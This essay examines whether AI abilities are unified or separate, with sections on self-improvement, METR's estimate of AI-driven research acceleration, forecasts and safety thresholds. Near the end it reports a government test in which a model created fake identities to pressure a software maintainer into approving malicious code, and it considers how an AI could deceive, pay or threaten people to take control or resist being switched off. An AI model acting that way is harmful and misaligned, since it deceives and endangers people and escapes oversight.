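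Google DeepMind has proposed scoring AI systems on separate faculties without combining the scores into a total. The proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). AI systems would do the same unpublished tasks as a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. A system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of these adults it outperforms. Shane Legg, a co-author, helped to devise the single-number measure of universal intelligence in 2007.

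They suggest that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. But most people wouldn't meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, it would still be only about one in eleven. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still be as well-rounded as most people.

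### Changing the meaning of "intelligence"

A common charge against Bostrom's argument for taking AI risk seriously is that he uses "intelligence" in different senses at different steps. He argues that an AI could improve itself rapidly, acquire abilities such as hacking, strategy and social manipulation, and use them to pursue a goal as strange as making as many paperclips as possible. According to critics, each step needs its own meaning:

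- For rapid self-improvement, intelligence has to be a quantity that grows faster the more of it there is.
- For the wide set of abilities, it has to mean being able to do nearly every cognitive task that people can.
- For the strange goal, it has to mean skill at prediction and planning, which could serve any purpose.

If the critics are right, the argument is invalid, much like concluding that rivers lend money because rivers have banks and banks lend money.

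The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a similar charge about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They argue that the thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end, while the claim that AI could escape human control is about general intelligence. A generally intelligent system, they argue, could also consider whether its ends were worth pursuing.

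One way to answer both charges is to restate the argument without the word "intelligence". The argument then claims that a system could outperform people at virtually all cognitive tasks, including planning, hacking and persuasion, and that the same system could have goals that are bad for us. Neither claim refers to a single quantity. Critics can still deny the second claim, but they can no longer object that "intelligence" has changed its meaning.

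They might deny it because the cognitive tasks would include moral reflection, and a machine that reflected well might give up on paperclips. But someone can reason well about morality without acting on it. A professor can teach an excellent course on the ethics of eating meat and then order a steak, and brilliant people have often served terrible causes. These cases show that great ability doesn't guarantee good motives, but they don't show how often machines would have one without the other. People sometimes change their goals after thinking about them, so the restated argument shows that such a machine could keep pursuing paperclips, not that it would.

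Even with this restatement, the claim about rapid self-improvement needs separate evidence about how AI research works. A system could be better than people at every task, including AI research, without each improvement making the next one easier.

### Superintelligence with serious gaps

System A is far better than the human in two domains and clearly worse in one, judgment. It isn't ultraintelligent by Good's definition, which allows no exceptions. It might qualify under Bostrom's if judgment were the one weak domain among hundreds, but not if it were one of only three domains. It also matters which domain is weak. A machine that couldn't make sense of music could still do nearly everything else, but one that couldn't store new memories would struggle with any job that lasted months.

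It also matters whether the system can work around the gap. People with poor memories use notebooks, and a language model can reread a long record of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can create an illusion of general ability, because rereading everything takes a lot of computation and eventually fails on long projects. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Testing the whole system makes more sense for predicting what an AI can do in the world, provided the tests are long enough to show where workarounds fail.

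How much a gap matters also depends on who chooses the tasks. An assistant that takes whatever work comes in will perform at roughly its average, which for System A is 75 if the three kinds of work are equally common. In a contest, an opponent can target a weakness, as the people who beat superhuman Go programs did. If the opponent can always make the contest a test of judgment, A effectively scores 40 and loses to the human. But if A can choose where to compete, it can stick to maths, where it scores 95.

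An AI can therefore be dangerous without being superintelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids. Each would need particular abilities, but it could still be bad at many other things. A ban that covered only AI better than people at essentially all cognitive tasks would allow such a machine.

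## Would separate abilities prevent an intelligence explosion?

Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. In I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), such a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and people now also call the process recursive self-improvement (RSI).

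Good's argument seems to require one quantity, intelligence, that each machine has more of than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, replaced it with specific abilities. His version makes three claims:

1. People can build a machine that has more of some ability than they do.
2. The more of this ability a system has, the better it is at building systems with that ability, at least in proportion.
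3. Some other ability that we care about rises along with it.

If these claims hold, both abilities explode unless something prevents it. In one of Chalmers's examples, the ability to program improves itself, and some specific kind of reasoning improves with it.

The feedback loop needs only one domain, AI research. A machine could be brilliant at designing AI but poor at unrelated tasks such as telling jokes, so the loop could start even if Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions. But if abilities are separate, the loop might improve little besides AI research. Each new model could write better training code but be no better at medicine or diplomacy. Chalmers accepts that the link between the loop and each other ability needs its own argument, and he finds the link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

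Skills transfer only partially, but an automated lab wouldn't have to rely on transfer. DeepSeek's staff trained a separate specialist model for each domain and then combined them, and automated researchers could do the same for medicine or law. This would probably work best where a computer can check the answers, and worst where the only good test is what happens to patients or customers years later.

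### One slow step

AI research takes several abilities. Researchers write code, but they also decide which experiments are worth running, wait for the results and work out what they mean.

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work a hundred times faster but can't help with the other ten. The project now takes 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 days, so it is about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only ten times faster, because the other ten days would remain. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the speedup of the whole is

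1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the work that AI does 100 times faster | Speedup of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

The slow part may not stay slow. Before AI, halving those ten days would have saved 5% of the project's time. Now it would save nearly half, so the lab has much more reason to try. It could train models on the missing skill, or have AI plan experiments more carefully so that it needs fewer.

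Faster coding already seems to help researchers, though by less than the increase in code suggests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

Other parts of the work are harder to speed up. Large training runs take weeks or months, and experiments need chips, however fast the researchers think. A lab can avoid some of the waiting by running several projects at once, but it would still be short of chips. A missing ability could also hold research back. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. Human researchers learn from experience all the time, but in July 2026 there was little evidence that the models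 did.

An intelligence explosion requires gains that keep producing further gains, so a one-time speedup wouldn't be enough, even a hundredfold one. Chalmers considers the possibility that a 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would level off at about 21%, whereas fifty steps of 10% would multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Chalmers and Bostrom don't give enough support for their assumptions about growth. In 2010 there was almost no evidence about whether gains would keep producing further gains, but now there is some.

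### AI research at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a small team from METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at the question so far. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times.

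The public estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. The scores come mostly from tasks with clear answers, so they don't measure how much faster models are improving at work that needs judgment.

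METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

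If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling:

- Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
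- Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress is proportional to √(work × computing power), so going two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much work.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain, close to Cotra's figure, though people often misjudge how much AI helps them. If both are roughly right, bottlenecks have reduced a tenfold gain in researchers' work to a doubling of progress, slowing the feedback loop a great deal but not stopping it.

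Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a different explanation. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, but labs also need computing power for experiments. When AI produces more ideas to test, a lab has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

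labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

A lab with the same computing power needs about 7.4 times as much labour to triple its progress. If it also triples its computing power for experiments, it needs only three times as much labour. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for the extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If he is right, further acceleration will depend more on chips and electricity, which even a very capable AI can't produce instantly.

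A new method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that three of four measures of AI ability accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. Those models arrived in 2024, so METR's comparison period already includes them. They can't easily explain a further doubling since late 2025, though another new method might.

### Will the acceleration continue?

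In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes from METR's findings that AI is much more likely to fully automate AI research soon than he had thought. He is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, because every step in this feedback loop has to be strong enough. Better models have to do much more research, the extra research has to be useful even when computing power is limited, and it has to lead to still better models.

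Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the strictest bottleneck theories, which imply that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power also grows faster. This inference is weaker if Tadepalli is right, because then the computing power for experiments did grow faster. Davidson also thinks shortages of computing power could become a problem later. Even if acceleration doesn't lead to further acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

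The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew a bolder conclusion from METR's report. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

They separate AI research from everything else in their forecasts, much as Chalmers does. By their definition, a superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

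Lifland and colleagues got similar dates for the superhuman researcher from several methods. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The agreement is limited evidence for these dates, since most of the methods use the same METR estimate or other data from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors.

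Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks such a researcher would quickly lead to AI that can do all white-collar work, because it could build better AIs. This assumes that clever research can find ways to train every remaining ability. That may be true of legal drafting but much less true of building trust with a client over several years.

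### Many inventors and many services

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued against the idea that one AI project could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he said that innovation mostly comes from many small improvements made in many places. He thinks a powerful mind needs a large stock of good tools and knowledge, which no single insight could replace. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky distinguishes a local explosion from one distributed across many projects. Hanson objects mainly to the local kind, and he has written about economies that double within weeks.

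The current state of AI partly supports him. Labs combine many separate improvements, and the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly level. But small improvements can add up quickly if thousands of AI researchers are looking for them. Small leads would also matter more. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

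Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, accepts that AI could improve AI rapidly but doubts that this requires a single self-improving mind. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded job such as translating documents or designing circuits. One of these jobs is developing new services. Drexler argues that the collection could eventually do everything a superintelligence could do, even if no single system had general ability or goals of its own.

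Drexler's account gives good reason to think that separate abilities would not prevent an explosion. It also offers some hope about safety, since a translation service has no obvious reason to resist being switched off. However, customers often want one system that can take on a whole project, and companies now sell general-purpose agents to meet that demand. Research on transfer suggests that one network can learn several domains with little loss, so there may be little technical reason to keep the services separate. And if somebody gives a collection of services a broad goal and lets it choose the means, the collection may behave much like a single agent.

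### From better AI to a different world

Even an AI that was better than us at everything would need time to change how hospitals and factories work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will probably transform society over decades, as electricity did. Companies have to turn new methods into products, and people have to reorganise their work around them.

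They think the delay is especially long where mistakes are dangerous. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay, quotes one of their examples. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

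This is a much better argument against a sudden transformation of medicine than against rapid progress inside AI companies. A lab can use a new model for its own research as soon as it finishes training, without approval from hospitals or regulators. Criminals don't wait for approval either, so harmful uses might spread faster than beneficial ones.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) grants that AI might quickly get far beyond human experts after automating AI research. Some people expect technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft to follow within a couple of years, but the essay says hardly anyone has worked out how hard these would be to build. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying the number of AI workers and the equipment they control, and estimating how long they would take to build it.

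Such estimates have sometimes worked. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could make a rocket fast enough for space travel, and a rocket first reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI, which gives this example, admits that it chose successful ones.

To address the objection that we can't predict what a superintelligence would invent, Epoch AI suggests first considering what a billion AIs could do if each matched the best human experts. If they could develop nanotechnology in a few years, smarter AIs could too. The method is less useful for ruling inventions out, because smarter AIs might succeed where expert-level ones failed. Some physical growth might also be very fast. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that robots could build, and found that its capacity could double in weeks.

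Williams brings many of these doubts together. He thinks AI will probably speed up its own development more slowly, have more uneven abilities, and affect the world more gradually than enthusiasts predict. But he thinks the enthusiasts are right about the direction, and that no sceptical argument he knows of is decisive.

One of Williams's general reasons is that such enormous, fast changes are extremely rare. That is a sensible starting point, but it shouldn't outweigh direct evidence for long. Lifland and colleagues now infer an acceleration that they didn't expect, even though they were among the most bullish forecasters. If Williams is right about the pace, people will still have to prepare for AI that far exceeds them in many domains, but they will have more time to do it.

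### Dangers that need only a few abilities

An AI with uneven abilities could be very dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. Hacking requires few of the abilities that make up human intelligence, and AI is already extremely good at it. According to Mantell and Stewart, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026. This was over 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws by itself. Many of these disclosures probably came from defenders, but attackers could use the same ability.

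Some attacks combine hacking with persuasion. Bot Mutiny reports that during a British government test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Investigators found no evidence of real-world harm. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, an AI only as persuasive as a good con artist could talk to millions of people at once.

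Taking control of the world and keeping it would probably require much broader competence. Computers need electricity, repairs and replacement chips, which people currently supply. To do without people, an AI would need robots that could run mines, power stations and chip factories, and today's robots are far from able to do this.

But an AI could also pay, deceive or threaten people into doing this work. Several AIs could make up for one another's weaknesses, and fast AI research could remove some of them. Christiano used to emphasise how smooth AI progress would be. According to Mowshowitz, he now thinks a takeover might be possible within 6 to 12 months, and he has called for a pause.

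### One threshold or several?

Governments and companies often use thresholds to decide when an AI needs extra safeguards. A general threshold applies to a model's overall capability or to something that roughly tracks it. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies' safety policies often set separate thresholds for domains such as biology, hacking and AI research.

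Each kind of threshold can miss a dangerous model. Imagine that a regulator scores two models on four abilities:

| | Hacking | Biology | Persuasion | Planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 95 | 40 | 45 | 40 | 55 |
| Model Q | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

A rule for models that average above 70 would restrict Q but not P, and a rule for models that score above 80 in a single domain would do the reverse.

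Suppose each score is the model's percentage chance of completing one step of that kind in an attack. If the attack takes only one hacking step, P succeeds 95% of the time and Q 75%. If it takes one step of each kind, and the steps are independent, P succeeds 7% of the time and Q 32%. But a skilled criminal working with P could do the steps P is weak at, making P the more dangerous of the two.

Separate thresholds also require someone to think of each danger in advance. A general threshold might catch dangers that nobody listed, but it would also restrict many harmless models. If all abilities rose together, it wouldn't matter much which kind of threshold a regulator chose. Since benchmark scores tend to rise together, but not perfectly, it seems sensible to use a general score as an early warning that takes little effort, and then test dangerous abilities separately.

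There is a good case for giving AI research its own threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic's policy sets one at twice the fastest sustained rate of capabilities progress before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that models from July 2026 had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, although METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

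A threshold at full automation would probably come too late. In the project that took 100 days, AI made research nine times faster while people still did a tenth of the original work. Anthropic had argued in an earlier risk report that the risk was very low because its models couldn't fully automate research. In May, METR (2026) criticised that report for overlooking acceleration from partial automation.

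Oldenburg and colleagues argue that disagreements about safety often come from different views of intelligence. They say that people who hold the single-capacity view treat superintelligence as the main risk and look for one general solution to alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. People who hold the many-abilities view see different threats in different domains, want a separate solution for each, and tend to focus on nearer-term risks.

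This may describe many researchers, but neither set of priorities follows from the view of intelligence it is paired with. Someone who thinks abilities are separate could worry most about an engineered pandemic, which would be a catastrophe even if the AI that designed the pathogen could do nothing else. Someone who believes in a single capacity could still want separate tests for hacking and biology, since a model's training and tools affect what it can do in each. On the many-abilities view, AI research would still need especially close monitoring, because an AI that was good enough at it could help build the abilities it lacked.
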